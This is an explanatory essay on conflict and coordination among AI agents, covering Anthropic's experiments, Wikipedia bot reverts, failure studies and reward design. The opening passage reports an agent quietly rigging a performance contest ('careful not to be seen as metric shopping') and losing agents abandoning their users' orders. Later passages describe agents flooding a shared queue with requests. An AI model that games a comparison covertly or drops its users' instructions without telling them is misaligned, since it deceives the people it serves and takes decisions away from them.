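How the agents end their conflict matters more to those users than the fact that it ended. If the agents stop work and ask a person to decide, the users learn that their orders clash. They can then choose a language together or find out that one of the orders was a mistake.

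In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents settled which of the three languages to use by holding a performance contest. The agent assigned to Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but favor Rust, and warned itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The Rust version won, and the other two agents stopped following their users' orders.

The Rust agent served its user well but dishonestly. The losing agents kept a promise to each other at their users' expense. Those users might have chosen their languages for reasons that a performance test can't measure, such as the skills of the engineers who would maintain the program. The users had no chance to mention these reasons because the agents negotiated the contest themselves.

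If the losing agents refused every concession, the result would be no better, because the conflict would restart. An agent can stop changing the program without accepting that its user's order is void, and report the clash to the user. This is slower, but it leaves the decision with people who can change the orders. Anthropic counts both agreements to stand down and agreements reached by other means as truces, so the 98% figure doesn't measure how often users got to decide.

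### Millions of requests

Agents can also overwhelm a shared system without attacking anyone. Anthropic asked agents to manage queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity. When the agents had no other way to coordinate, they set up programs that contacted the system 30 times a second to get their jobs accepted. In one run, they made 2.4 million job requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

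The agents had the same incentive here as on the shared test server and in the experiment where five agents requested too much computing capacity, but here they overused the system just by making requests. The figures come from a single run, and Anthropic gives no comparison with a less busy queue, so they show the volume of requests but not how many jobs it prevented.

The agents' similarity made these problems worse. Anthropic points out that copies of one model tend to choose the same action even when they have many options. When 30 agents started work on a game at the same time, 18 gave the same name to their branch, a separate line of development in the shared code. If agents all retry immediately when a queue is busy, they keep colliding. Waiting for a random period would spread out their requests.

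A much simpler experiment suggests that random restraint can work well. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026), seven agents repeatedly chose whether to use a resource with room for between one and six of them. The agents used very small language models to predict demand from recent rounds. In the more elaborate groups, they also adjusted how closely they followed those predictions, and some formed factions. When there was room for fewer than about half of the agents, the elaborate groups overloaded the resource more often than a group that chose at random. With more room, they almost never overloaded it.

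The random group had an important advantage because Johnson set each agent's chance of using the resource to the capacity divided by the number of agents, two numbers that the agents in the other groups didn't know. With room for one agent out of seven, each random agent tries with a probability of 1/7, and two or more try at once in about 26% of rounds. The group with factions overloaded the resource in 91.5% of rounds. This difference supports telling agents how much capacity there is, or building the right amount of restraint into the system, more than it supports using unintelligent agents.

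### When agents hold back

Agents with separate payoffs don't always take too much. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) reports more cooperation than Nash equilibrium predicts. The agents ran Gemini Pro and played two games. One was a Cournot game, economists' standard model of firms that each choose how much to produce. If agent i chooses the quantity xᵢ and the total is X, its payoff is xᵢ(15 − X), which has the same form as the payoff on the shared test server.

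With two agents, each chooses a quantity of 5 at equilibrium and gets a payoff of 25. If both chose 3.75, each would get 28.1. In one run, both began at 5. Agent 1 then dropped to 4 while agent 2 stayed at 5, which lowered agent 1's payoff to 24 and raised agent 2's to 30. Agent 1 dropped further anyway, to 3.75. Agent 2 then dropped to 4, and by the fifth round both were at 3.75.

Yao and colleagues describe this as a change in what each agent maximizes. In a simplified version of their model, agent 1 maximizes its own payoff plus θ times agent 2's. Its best choice then satisfies

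θ = (15 − 2x₁ − x₂) / x₂

When both agents choose 5, θ is 0, the value for an entirely self-interested agent. θ is 0.4 when agent 1 first drops to 4, and 1 when both choose 3.75. An agent with a θ of 1 weighs the other's payoff equally with its own, so in effect it pursues the team's total payoff.

But an agent that cares only about its own total over ten rounds may make the same choices if it expects the other to reciprocate. Agent 1's choices at the end of the game support this second explanation. It raised its quantity to 4.5 in the ninth round and 5.25 in the last, when the other agent could no longer respond. It also reacted to its partner's choices, raising its quantity to 5 when the researchers made the partner choose 5.625 and returning to 3.75 when the partner cut back to 2.5.

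In the other game, two agents bid for a resource worth 2 in total to either agent, and each got a share in proportion to its bid. At equilibrium, both bid 0.5 and each keeps 0.5 after paying its bid. If both bid 0.1, each keeps 0.9. At one point, agent 1 had bid 0.1 against a bid of 0.2 and earned 0.57. It could have earned about 0.94 by raising its bid to 0.43 if the other agent had stayed at 0.2, but it kept bidding 0.1 to encourage the other agent to lower its bid.

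This cooperation helped the agents but produced no overall gain, because the resource was worth 2 in total however they divided it. Lower bids only moved money from the seller to the agents. If the seller was relying on competition, this was collusion. On a shared test server, the same restraint would produce an overall gain, because nobody profits from the slowdown.

The published prompt for the bidding game also gave agents a lot of help. It included an explanation that lower bids would benefit everyone, and advice to signal their willingness to cooperate, match low bids and punish high ones. When Yao and colleagues told agents to consider only the current round, the agents moved to the equilibrium. With a prompt that described a repeated game but gave no such advice, agents changed their choices slowly, and the result depended on their random first moves.

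Groups of more than two agents failed to cooperate when they saw only the total of everyone's choices, even though an agent needs only that total to calculate its payoff. Without individual figures, an agent can't tell who is holding back or whom to punish. Cooperation also broke down abruptly when one agent valued the resource much more than the other. Users of a shared system often differ this much. Nadia's tests, for example, had to finish before Monday's review, while Rosa's build could wait until Friday.

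## Records of agents at work: Wikipedia bots and failure logs

Wikipedia has one of the longest public records of automated agents at work outside experiments. Simple programs were editing the same pages there long before language models could.

### Bots that revert bots

Wikipedia's volunteers run programs called bots, which fix links, undo vandalism and do other routine editing. Each bot has its own account and generally needs approval for its task. All the bots are supposed to improve the same encyclopedia, and none is scored individually.

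Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues (2017), in *Even good bots fight*, studied how often these bots undo each other's work. They took every edit in 13 language editions from roughly Wikipedia's first ten years, starting in 2001, and identified 1,549 bots. A revert is an edit that restores an earlier version of a page. To find reverts, they computed a code called a hash from the page's full text after each edit. If a hash reappeared, the page had returned to an earlier version, and they counted this as a revert of whoever had made the first edit after that version.

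On English Wikipedia, the average bot reverted other bots 105 times over the decade, compared with 3 times for humans. The bot average was 24 on German Wikipedia and 185 on Portuguese Wikipedia. These totals are high largely because bots edit so much. Reverts made up a smaller share of bots' edits than of humans', and bots also had a smaller share of their edits reverted.

When two bots reverted each other, the reverts were typically about a month apart. Between humans, the typical gaps were two minutes, a day or a year. Bots were also more likely than humans to take turns, which a reciprocity score measures by how often the reverting editor changes from one revert to the next. If bots A and B alternate over six reverts, the reverting bot changes all five possible times and the score is 1. If A makes all six, the score is 0. Most pairs of humans had low scores, while many pairs of bots had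 middling or high ones.

Tsvetkova and colleagues concluded that well-meaning bots can end up in "continuous disagreement", sometimes for years. Most of the disagreement involved bots that maintained links between language editions. The researchers suggested that the editions had slightly different naming rules and that bot owners had no formal way to coordinate. Two bots that followed different rules could keep reversing each other's changes to the same link.

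### Mostly maintenance

In March 2013, a bot called Addbot undid 146,614 edits by other bots on English Wikipedia in 20 days. Those edits had added links between language editions, and Wikipedia had since moved such links to a central database. Wikipedia's bot approvals group had approved a request from Addbot's operator to remove the redundant copies. Geiger and Halfaker (2017), in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, use this case to argue that when one bot reverts another, it does not always mean the two are in conflict.

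They collected 924,945 reverts of one bot by another, 561,936 of them on articles. They investigated individual cases using approval records, discussions between developers, and the summaries that bots attach to their edits. They used this material to write more than 60 text patterns, sorted the reverts by type, and checked random samples by hand. Two kinds of maintenance, updating links between language editions and fixing double redirects, accounted for 95.8% of the reverts on articles.

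A redirect is a page that sends readers to another page. In February 2009, an editor renamed the article on relations between Japan and the United States by adding spaces around the dash. One old redirect now led to a second redirect, so a bot called Xqbot pointed it straight at the new title. Seven months later, another editor removed the spaces, and DarknessBot updated the same redirect. This restored the text from before Xqbot's edit, so it counts as a revert. But the two bots ran the same code for this task, so either would have made the same edit as the other in the same situation.

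| | Tsvetkova and colleagues | Geiger and Halfaker |
|---|---|---|
| Language editions | 13 | 7 |
| Period | 2001 to 2010 or 2011 | 2001 to 2016 |
| Main finding | 105 reverts of other bots per English bot, against 3 for humans | 93.9% of reverts on articles never answered on the same article |
| Interpretation | Bots often disagree, sometimes for years | At most 4% of reverts on articles are conflict, and probably about 0.5% |

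The 4% is a cautious upper limit. It covers known fights, reverts that fit no pattern, and reverts whose summary contained the word "revert", which together made up 3.5%. Geiger and Halfaker reached 0.5% by keeping only the reverts in these groups that came within 180 days and involved two bots that had reverted each other on the same page. That left 3,007 reverts.

The two papers seem to contradict each other about whether bots retaliate because they measured different things. Tsvetkova and colleagues followed each pair of bots across all the pages they edited. If Xqbot updates one redirect after DarknessBot, and DarknessBot later updates a different one after Xqbot, the pair counts as taking turns even though neither bot answered the other. Geiger and Halfaker counted a revert as answered only if the other bot responded on the same article.

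The 0.5% may understate how common conflict was in the earlier period. It covers all 16 years, and reverts peaked in 2013, when the cleanup of redundant links added many harmless reverts to the total. Geiger and Halfaker also think conflicts became rarer as Wikipedia's rules for bots matured. Both were longtime Wikipedia contributors who had worked for its parent foundation. That experience helped them interpret the records but may also have made them sympathetic to the system. They published their code and samples so that others could check their judgments.

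### When bots really fought

Mathbot maintained lists of mathematics articles. It wrote out the display text of every link, even when that text was identical to the article's title. One of FrescoBot's tasks was to delete such duplicates, and Mathbot put them back the next time it updated its lists. This went on from April 2010 to October 2012, with 41 back-and-forth reverts. The programs conflicted because they were written to produce different text, though their developers had no quarrel. Mathbot's developer fixed the problem after another editor mentioned it.

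People did care about another dispute involving Mathbot. Its lists linked to redirects and to disambiguation pages, which help readers choose between articles with similar titles. Other bots replaced these links because Wikipedia's guidelines discouraged such links, but Mathbot's developer insisted that the lists were a useful index. Editors debated this for two months and 17,500 words before agreeing to keep separate lists outside the encyclopedia's articles. A table of reverts wouldn't distinguish this dispute from the one over duplicate text.

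In July 2016, a bug made CyberBot II damage references it was supposed to repair. AnomieBOT restored them, and CyberBot II damaged them again. The two bots made 396 reverts on 15 pages, including 41 in four days on one page. CyberBot II's automatic summaries still read "Rescuing 1 sources", so a bot's description of its edits can be wrong.

A revert count shows which account undid a change, how soon, and whether the other account responded. Quick, repeated reverts on one page are a better sign of conflict than a large total, but they are not nearly enough to establish it. Geiger and Halfaker list 30,642 reverts that came within 180 days and were part of an exchange on a single page, and they classify nine in ten of these as routine. For example, one bot adds a notice when an administrator locks a page, and another removes it when the lock expires.

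Revert counts also miss some conflicts. If one bot reverts another's edit and the second bot never restores it, the log shows a single revert, which looks like routine maintenance. If a bot deletes only part of another's edit, the page doesn't return to an earlier version, so this method doesn't detect a revert.

### What "inter-agent misalignment" means

Logs of language-model agents usually include the agents' messages, so researchers can examine what the agents wrote as well as who changed what. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri and colleagues (2025) read logs from popular systems in which several agents work on one task, such as ChatDev, which gives agents the roles of a small software company. The researchers defined a failure as a run that didn't achieve its task. From the logs, they derived 14 kinds of failure in three groups: system design, inter-agent misalignment,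 and checking the finished work.

Three people independently labeled 15 logs. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.88, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. If coders would agree half the time by chance, a kappa of 0.88 means they agreed 94% of the time. A language model then applied the same labels to a larger collection, which grew to 1,642 logs from seven systems. It agreed less closely with the human coders, with a kappa of 0.77.

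Inter-agent misalignment made up about 37% of the failures in the paper's first version and 32% in the larger collection, where it broke down as follows:

| Failure | Share of all failures |
|---|---|
| An agent's action doesn't match its own reasoning | 13.2% |
| The work drifts away from the task | 7.4% |
| An agent doesn't ask about something unclear | 6.8% |
| A conversation restarts and loses its progress | 2.2% |
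| An agent ignores another agent's input | 1.9% |
| An agent withholds useful information | 0.9% |

None of these labels means that the agents had different goals, and the most common one doesn't require a second agent. Readers may misunderstand "misalignment" here because in AI safety it usually means that a system's goals differ from what people want. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), for instance, lists "conflicting objectives" among the failures in this group. *ToMAS* (2026) comes closer to what the labels describe. It refers to agents that don't correctly track one another's roles, knowledge or intentions, but leaves out agents that don't act on their own reasoning.

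Failures labeled as ignored input or withheld information are the most likely to involve a conflict, and together they make up less than 3% of all failures. Even these may have innocent causes. In one of the paper's examples, a supervising agent repeatedly failed to log in to an app. The agent responsible for the app didn't mention that the username had to be a phone number, and the supervisor didn't ask, though neither gained anything from the failure.

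But these figures don't show that conflict is rare among agents. The scheme has no label for clashing goals, so a coder who saw an agent hiding a fact from a rival would have had to file it under withheld information. Cemri and colleagues didn't claim their list was complete. The systems they studied also gave agents parts of one job, usually without individual rewards, so the agents had little reason to compete.

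### Overlapping changes on GitHub

Coding agents leave a larger public record on GitHub, where developers store and review code. In *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub*, Xu, Subramanian and Karthik (2026) took one pair of overlapping pull requests by agents from each of several hundred projects and replayed the merge to see how they clashed. In 58% of the reported clashes, both pull requests edited the same part of a file. In 27%, one edited a file that the other deleted, and in 15%, both created the same file with different contents.

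Xu and colleagues interpret the last two kinds as agents disagreeing about whether a file should exist, or writing the same file without knowing about each other. But the record doesn't establish either. A pull request stays open until someone merges or closes it, so two can overlap even if one agent finished weeks before the other began. A developer might also ask for several versions of a change, intending to keep only the best, and would then expect them to conflict. The researchers note that the merging software can detect overlapping lines but not conflicting intentions.

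It also misses clashes that don't involve the same lines. If one agent adds a required input to a function while another writes code that calls the function the old way, the changes may merge cleanly and then fail to run.

Another collection, *AgenticFlict* (2026), records whether each pull request clashed with the project's main version. Xu and colleagues report that 27.67% did. But the simulated merges covered only pull requests that were still open or had been closed without merging. A clash is a reason not to merge a change, so the rate among all agents' pull requests is probably lower.

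### First-hand accounts

A few developers have described running several agents on their own projects. *When your agents start breaking each other's code* describes a day when agents closed 135 issues across 11 projects. Each change was correct by its own specification, but the specifications did not account for each other, and nobody had reviewed the changes together. The developer cites a database lock in one project as proof of the problem. The agents may have had incompatible instructions or merely lacked a way to coordinate, but nothing in the account suggests that one was trying to beat another.

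In Bernstein's *Ten agents one release* (2026), a developer had ten coding agents build ten features for one release in an afternoon. Each agent worked in its own copy of the code without looking at the others' work. This kept the agents from overwriting each other, but the developer still had to resolve three merge conflicts afterwards, when combining about 12,000 lines of changes in an order that respected their dependencies.

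Knowing about the danger isn't always enough to avoid it. The narrator of *I told a sub-agent to check before committing. Minutes later, I didn't* (2026) told an agent to check for others' changes before saving its work to a shared repository. Minutes later, the narrator saved two files there without checking, while two other agents were running deletions in the same repository. An agent that skips this check can save another agent's unfinished changes along with its own, even when all the agents want the same result.

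The most serious behavior is the least documented. Anthropic based its turf-war experiment on something it had seen in real-world deployment, but it doesn't identify the agents, their orders, or the damage they did in its article. The company had direct access to the case, so its statement is good evidence that something similar occurred. But outsiders can't tell whether the deployed agents had contradictory orders, like those in the experiment, or were supposed to be working on a shared job.

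### Missing motives and missing cases

An agent that deletes a teammate's change leaves the same line in a log whether it was protecting its own score, following a different plan for the same goal, or working from an old copy of the file. The agents' instructions would help narrow down the reason, but companies rarely publish them.

Geiger and Halfaker could often find the cause of a revert because Wikipedia has public approval records and bot owners who answer questions. But they needed years of experience with the site to interpret the evidence.

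Collections of failed tasks omit conflicts that occur in successful ones. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) distinguishes agents that are "failing incompetently" from those that "fail competently" by strategically pursuing their own goals. An agent of the second kind might take a teammate's credit or computing time without causing the task to fail.

Looking only at failures also makes it hard to identify their causes. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) deliberately studies only runs that ended in a wrong answer, and notes that it doesn't capture problems in successful runs. Finding that agents ignored a teammate in 40% of failed runs, for example, would suggest that this helped cause the failures only if it happened less often in successful runs.

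Published stories are even more selective. Suppose 1,000 teams of agents work for a day and 20 of them have a serious clash. If developers publish accounts of half the clashes but only 1% of the uneventful days, there will be 10 accounts of clashes and about 10 of uneventful days. About half of the accounts would then describe clashes, although only 2% of the teams had one. Press coverage can add to the distortion, as it did with Wikipedia's bots. GroupLens' *Are Bots Ravaging Online Encyclopedias?* notes that the first study led to stories of raging bot wars.

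Conflicts can also be underreported. A company may keep quiet about an incident that would worry its customers, and a developer who is promoting a tool has reason to write about the projects that went well. The account of Bernstein's release, for example, names the websites and newsletter where its author hoped to publicize it. Some clashes go unreported because nobody notices them, as happened for more than two years with Mathbot and FrescoBot, even though all their edits were public.

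## Designing systems that keep one goal

A developer who wants several agents to pursue one goal can change the reward each agent gets for its actions, or arrange the work so that the agents have little to compete for. Rewards matter most when the developer trains the agents together. When agents only follow a prompt, rearranging the work is usually easier.

### Paying each agent for the difference it makes

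Local rewards can set agents against each other, and a team reward buries each agent's contribution in its teammates' luck. Wolpert and Tumer's answer was the difference reward, which is the team's result minus what it would have been without the agent:

Dᵢ = G(all agents) − G(all agents except i)

When agent i changes its action and the others keep theirs, the first term changes with the team's result. The second stays the same because agent i isn't part of it. Dᵢ therefore rises or falls by exactly as much as G, so the agent can't gain by making the team worse off.

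*Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates* states more generally that any reward equal to G minus something that depends only on the other agents is "factored", meaning that it ranks an agent's actions in the same order as G does. *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* concludes that a factored system can't have a tragedy of the commons, in which everyone ruins a shared resource by taking too much. *Avoiding Braess' Paradox through Collective Intelligence* warns that if the agents' rewards only add up to G, greedy agents can still drive G to its minimum.

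The shared test server shows the difference. There, G is X(10 − X). If Y is the load from everyone except agent i, then X = xᵢ + Y and

Dᵢ = X(10 − X) − Y(10 − Y) = xᵢ(10 − X) − xᵢY

The first part is the agent's own payoff, and the second is the externality, the slowdown the agent causes for the others. When the agent sends slightly more, Dᵢ changes at the rate 10 − 2X, which reaches zero at X = 5. Each agent therefore does best by bringing the total load to 5, however many agents there are, unless the others already exceed it. Ten agents now produce 25 in total, compared with 8.3 when they were self-interested. The externality term corrects their incentives in the same way as the charge per unit would.

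These rewards don't add up to the team's result. If ten agents each send 0.5, each receives 0.25, for a total of 2.5. This isn't a problem in training, where the total doesn't have to equal the team's result.

The subtraction also removes noise. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* notes that team rewards are often a poor choice because agents have trouble learning from them and somebody has to collect and distribute the whole team's result. If the ten agents' scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, the team reward has a standard deviation of 3.2. Removing one agent removes only its own score, so its difference reward is that score, with a standard deviation of 1. The agent learns as fast as it would from a local reward. If its actions do affect teammates, the difference reward includes those effects, which the local reward leaves out.

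Agents with difference rewards can still miscoordinate. In the climbing game, suppose agent 1's difference reward is the team's payoff minus what the payoff would be if agent 1 played the safe action, z. When both agents play y, that reward is 7 − 6 = 1. If agent 1 alone switches to x, it falls to −30 − 6 = −36. The agents therefore stay at 7, as they did with a team reward, although 11 is available.

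A developer also has to define "without agent i" carefully. Suppose agent B breaks agent A's bug fix and submits its own. If B had never acted, A's fix would have worked, so B deserves no credit. But if the developer only deletes B's fix and leaves A's broken, the bug remains and B appears essential. B has changed the second term, so the guarantee no longer holds. The "wonderful life utility" in *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* avoids this by resetting everything the agent affects to a fixed state, loosely as if the agent "had never existed".

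### Why fair shares can give bad incentives

The Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory, divides credit for a joint result fairly. Each agent gets credit for how much the result rises when it joins the team, averaged over every order in which the agents could join one at a time.

Suppose coders A and B each write a working fix for the same bug, and C tests it. A tested fix is worth 12, and anything less is worth nothing:

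| Order of joining | Credit to A | Credit to B | Credit to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| C, A, B | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Average | 2 | 2 | 8 |

The shares add up to 12, and the two interchangeable coders get the same amount. Difference rewards would be 0 for A, 0 for B and 12 for C, because the team can spare either coder but not the tester.

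If B instead wrote documentation worth 1 on its own, the team's total would rise to 13. A and C would each get a Shapley credit of 6, and B's would fall from 2 to 1 even though its work was more useful. B's difference reward would rise from 0 to 1.

Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, propose using Shapley values to train teams of language models. They argue that an agent duplicating another's work would earn almost nothing. But if the two pieces of work are equally good, as in the example, the two agents share the credit.

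On the test server, Shapley credit brings back the original conflict. If agent 1 joins first, it adds x₁(10 − x₁) to the total payoff. If it joins after agent 2, it adds x₁(10 − x₁ − 2x₂). The average is x₁(10 − x₁ − x₂), the same payoff that made it overload the server. The same is true for any number of agents. When two agents slow each other down, the Shapley value subtracts half of the joint loss from each agent's credit, but each would choose the right load only if the full loss were subtracted.

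A fair division can still be useful for billing users or understanding what happened, as long as the agents don't act on it. But it takes a lot of work to calculate, because the developer needs the result for every possible subset of the team, which means 8 subsets for three agents and 1,024 for ten.

### Credit inside language-model teams

*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) introduces SHARP, a training method for a planner that assigns research questions to workers with search tools. Every agent gets a team reward when the final answer is correct. Each worker also gets credit equal to the difference between the actual result and the result with that worker's part masked out, and the planner gets a share of its workers' positive credits. A third reward is for valid tool use. The paper calls the workers' credit Shapley-based, but the formula removes one worker from the full team, so it is closer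 to a difference reward.

With an 8-billion-parameter model, SHARP averaged 32.6% on four sets of questions, compared with 30.8% for the best team trained without individual credit and 27.9% for a single trained agent. The headline improvement of 14% over other teams is an average over several weaker methods. On one set, giving credit to only the planner raised the score from 47.0% to 47.6%, giving it to only the workers raised it to 48.0%, and giving it to both raised it to 50.8%.

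Even after this training, masking a worker corrected a wrong answer in 4% of cases, made a right answer wrong in 13%, and made no difference in the other 83%. Some of the workers in that last group were probably useless, but others may have found facts that a teammate also found, so masking only one of them didn't change the result.

Removing an agent can also mislead because later agents then receive input they would never normally see. In *The Trace Is the State*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) instead replace one message with another that the same agent might have written. They re-run everything that follows several times and compare the average results. Unlike removal, which measures the value of having the agent at all, this method measures the value of a single message.

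Chen and colleagues trained a two-agent team in which one agent planned the solution to a math problem and the other carried it out. The team solved 82.8% of 500 test problems, compared with 74.5% for a team trained with one shared score and the same number of runs per problem. Each figure is an average over five training runs. In a second comparison with a longer answer limit, their method improved the starting model by only 2.3 points on average.

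Re-running became much less informative in long chains. Chen and colleagues split the re-runs for each message into two halves and checked whether both halves ranked the alternatives in the same order. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.64 for the first agent in a two-agent chain, but 0.01 for the first agent in a ten-agent chain. Most of the drop occurred because the first agent's choice of message hardly affected the final answer in the longer chain.

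A developer can re-run a team of agents only if the team's full state is on record. If an agent has emailed a customer or deleted a live database, restoring the text of the conversation doesn't undo the action. *COSAC* (Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) avoids re-running the work by fitting a statistical model to past runs. The model estimates how the agents' choices affect the team's reward, including how an early choice affects what later agents do.

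In simulations, a plain team reward worked slightly better for two agents, while individual credit worked better for ten. Another experiment trained a planner, an implementer, a reviewer and a finalizer on ten coding tasks. Average reward during training was 0.948 with individual credit and 0.867 with a team reward. But one task accounted for 81% of the gain, the difference could be chance (p = 0.051), and in 22 of 30 paired runs both methods finished at the same reward. Individual credit seems to have sped up learning more than it changed the final reward.

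The teams trained with a shared reward already had one objective, so there was no conflict for individual credit to remove. It improved their learning, but these comparisons don't show that better credit reduces rivalry. Yadav and colleagues' bonus for sharing facts addressed something closer to a real conflict.

### Three ways to organize a swarm

Agents that follow prompts receive no reward while they work, so the developer has to rely on instructions and the division of labor. In an experiment where groups of Claude agents built a fantasy game, Anthropic tried three ways of organizing them. In one prompt, it told the agents to form teams and work together. In another, it specified the teams, such as core programming, artistic direction and play-testing. In the third, it appointed one agent chief executive and told the rest to take assignments from that agent.

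The choice of prompt made little difference, as all three versions produced bad games with confusing interfaces, steep learning curves, and speeds that people couldn't play at. Anthropic attributes this partly to the models' poor taste in games. A clearer chain of command can't give them better taste, though it might help on a task with an obvious measure of success. In Paliskara and colleagues' work, for example, team leads helped agents use a limited token budget.

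The model mattered more. As groups grew from 10 to 80 agents, those running the two oldest models merged a sharply falling fraction of their changes. Agents running newer models merged most of theirs, but apart from those running Sonnet 5, they mostly kept to their own files. Anthropic measured code sharing by how much of the code in an agent's files other agents had written, giving more weight to files the agent had mostly written itself. A score of 0 means the agent shared no files, and a score near 1 means it mostly made small additions to other agents' files.

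A high merge rate may only mean that the agents worked in separate files. That can be sensible, because agents can't overwrite each other's work in files they don't share. But separate files can still contain incompatible assumptions, such as different return formats, which a clean merge doesn't reveal.

Fixed territories can also keep agents from going where they are most useful. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. For comparison, other agents worked alone, each on an assigned part of the code. With Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, and the separate agents found 21 using 6.5 million. About half of the group's discoveries were outside the core code to which Anthropic had confined the separate agents. Within the core code, the two methods used a similar number of tokens per flaw, but only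 12 flaws were found by both. The group could move to promising areas, build its own tools and specialize, while the assignments ensured that an agent examined each chosen part of the code.

### A thousand agents and one theorem

Martin's team of 1,000 agents, running an early version of Claude Fable 5.2, produced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. One agent was the lead and 999 were helpers. Their task consisted of 60 statements: the theorem and 59 milestones on the way to it. They also received a one-sentence sketch of the classical argument, the necessary definitions, and 47 smaller results from an earlier proof.

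The lead had instructions to divide the problem and assign the parts, and the helpers had instructions to expect work from the lead and ask it about anything unclear. Beyond this, the agents had to organize themselves. They used a shared database to claim tasks, exchange notes and record finished work. Several features of the system removed common causes of conflict or wasted effort:

| Feature | What it prevents |
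|---|---|
| A separate virtual machine for each agent | Using up a teammate's memory or stopping its programs |
| A separate branch for each agent | Overwriting a teammate's unfinished work |
| Task claims in a shared database | Several agents unknowingly proving the same statement |
| A lead that assigns work | A standoff over tasks that nobody wants |
| An automatic proof checker | Getting credit for a false proof, or having to trust a teammate's word |

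Earlier, when about 100 agents shared one machine, more than half of the runs had to stop or restart because the machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power. Using separate machines solved this problem. In terms of the test-server model, it replaced a scarce pool with private allotments, so an agent no longer slowed its teammates down by working harder.

The checker helped in a different way, by letting every agent build on a finished result without judging the honesty or competence of whoever proved it. An agent can claim its work is ready when it isn't, but a proof in Lean, the language the agents used, has to pass the checker. Few tasks have such a strict test. A game, for example, may pass every automatic test and still not be fun to play.

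Mathematical work is also unusually easy to divide among agents. An agent that uses a teammate's result needs to understand the result but not its proof, and a correct proof stays correct when a teammate rewrites a different proof. In a large program, by contrast, a change to one part may affect the speed or behavior of many others.

An earlier proof took dozens of agents 11 days. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that the earlier proof contained 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. The new proof was one-seventh as long and took one-third as many tokens. However, the earlier agents ran a different model, used a specialized platform and had direction from a researcher, while the new team had results from the earlier proof to start from. Because of these differences, comparing the two runs can't show whether the lead, the database or the separate machines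 made the difference, or whether a thousand agents without a lead would have finished just as quickly.

The earlier project provides some evidence that a shared record of the work helps agents cooperate. Its first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the proof and stopped working together effectively. Moving to the platform solved this. The platform recorded how each statement depended on smaller ones and which pieces were ready for work. The new team's database gave agents a place to keep a similar record, although they had to design it themselves.

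### When one agent does better

A single agent has no teammates to compete with. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) measured when a team is worth using. They compared one agent with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, using up to nine models and giving teams and single agents the same total number of steps. In independent teams, the agents never communicated and a program joined their outputs. Centralized teams had a lead, decentralized teams talked among themselves, and hybrid teams had a lead and also talked among themselves.

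| Task | Single agent's success | Best team's relative change | Worst team's relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks with many tools | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

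On average, teams did 0.3% worse than a single agent, but the results varied widely between tasks. In financial analysis, one agent could study a company's regulatory filings while others looked at news and operations, and the lead agent combined their findings. In Minecraft, making an item took three steps: looking up the recipe, placing the materials and crafting the item. A centralized team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although only the third agent's work was necessary. Messaging each other took effort that a single agent would have spent on the task.

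Kim and colleagues also derived a rule of thumb that extra agents tend to hurt performance once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. The results in the table fit this rule only roughly. Decentralized teams did better than a single agent on the office tasks, where the single agent already succeeded 62.9% of the time, and centralized teams did much worse on command-line tasks, where the single agent succeeded 34.4% of the time. The threshold also depends on an estimated effect of team size that can't be distinguished from zero. Whether the work divides into independent parts seems a better guide than the 45% cutoff.

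Kim and colleagues also report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralized teams 4.4 times. These numbers estimate the extra work caused by failures of coordination, not how much more often the teams failed. Across all tasks, single agents failed 53.4% of the time and independent teams 63.0%, or about 1.2 times as often.

The losses in this study mostly reflect the overhead of coordination, because the agents had no separate scores to protect. Competing interests could make a team perform even worse. Equal computing isn't the only fair basis for comparison, though. A developer may accept some waste to finish sooner, or because one agent would struggle to keep track of a very large project. Carlini's 16 agents needed nearly 2,000 sessions and $20,000 to write their 100,000-line compiler, which could build the Linux kernel.

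If a team is worthwhile, a small one may use fewer tokens. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) varied the number of agents that built web applications. Each agent used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight, and in larger teams both the tokens per agent and the total rose. The paper's result covers token use, not the quality of the applications, and the best team size would probably differ for work that is easier to divide.

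### What unity costs

A lead can become a bottleneck. In the 28.7-hour Fermat run, a lead dealing with its 999 helpers one at a time would have had about 103 seconds for each. If every helper had asked one question that took a minute to answer, answering them would have taken more than half the run. A database that helpers can consult themselves avoids much of this delay. A lead can also misdirect everyone by making a bad plan or failing to read a message. In Paliskara and colleagues' dinner-order task, blocking the order until agents had read their messages helped, but a lead alone did not.

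Giving each agent clear ownership of one part of the job prevents disputes over those parts, but it may leave no agent responsible for how they fit together. One remedy is to make an agent responsible for the interfaces and for tests of the whole product. That agent needs the authority to change other agents' files, so some of the conflicts that ownership prevented could return.

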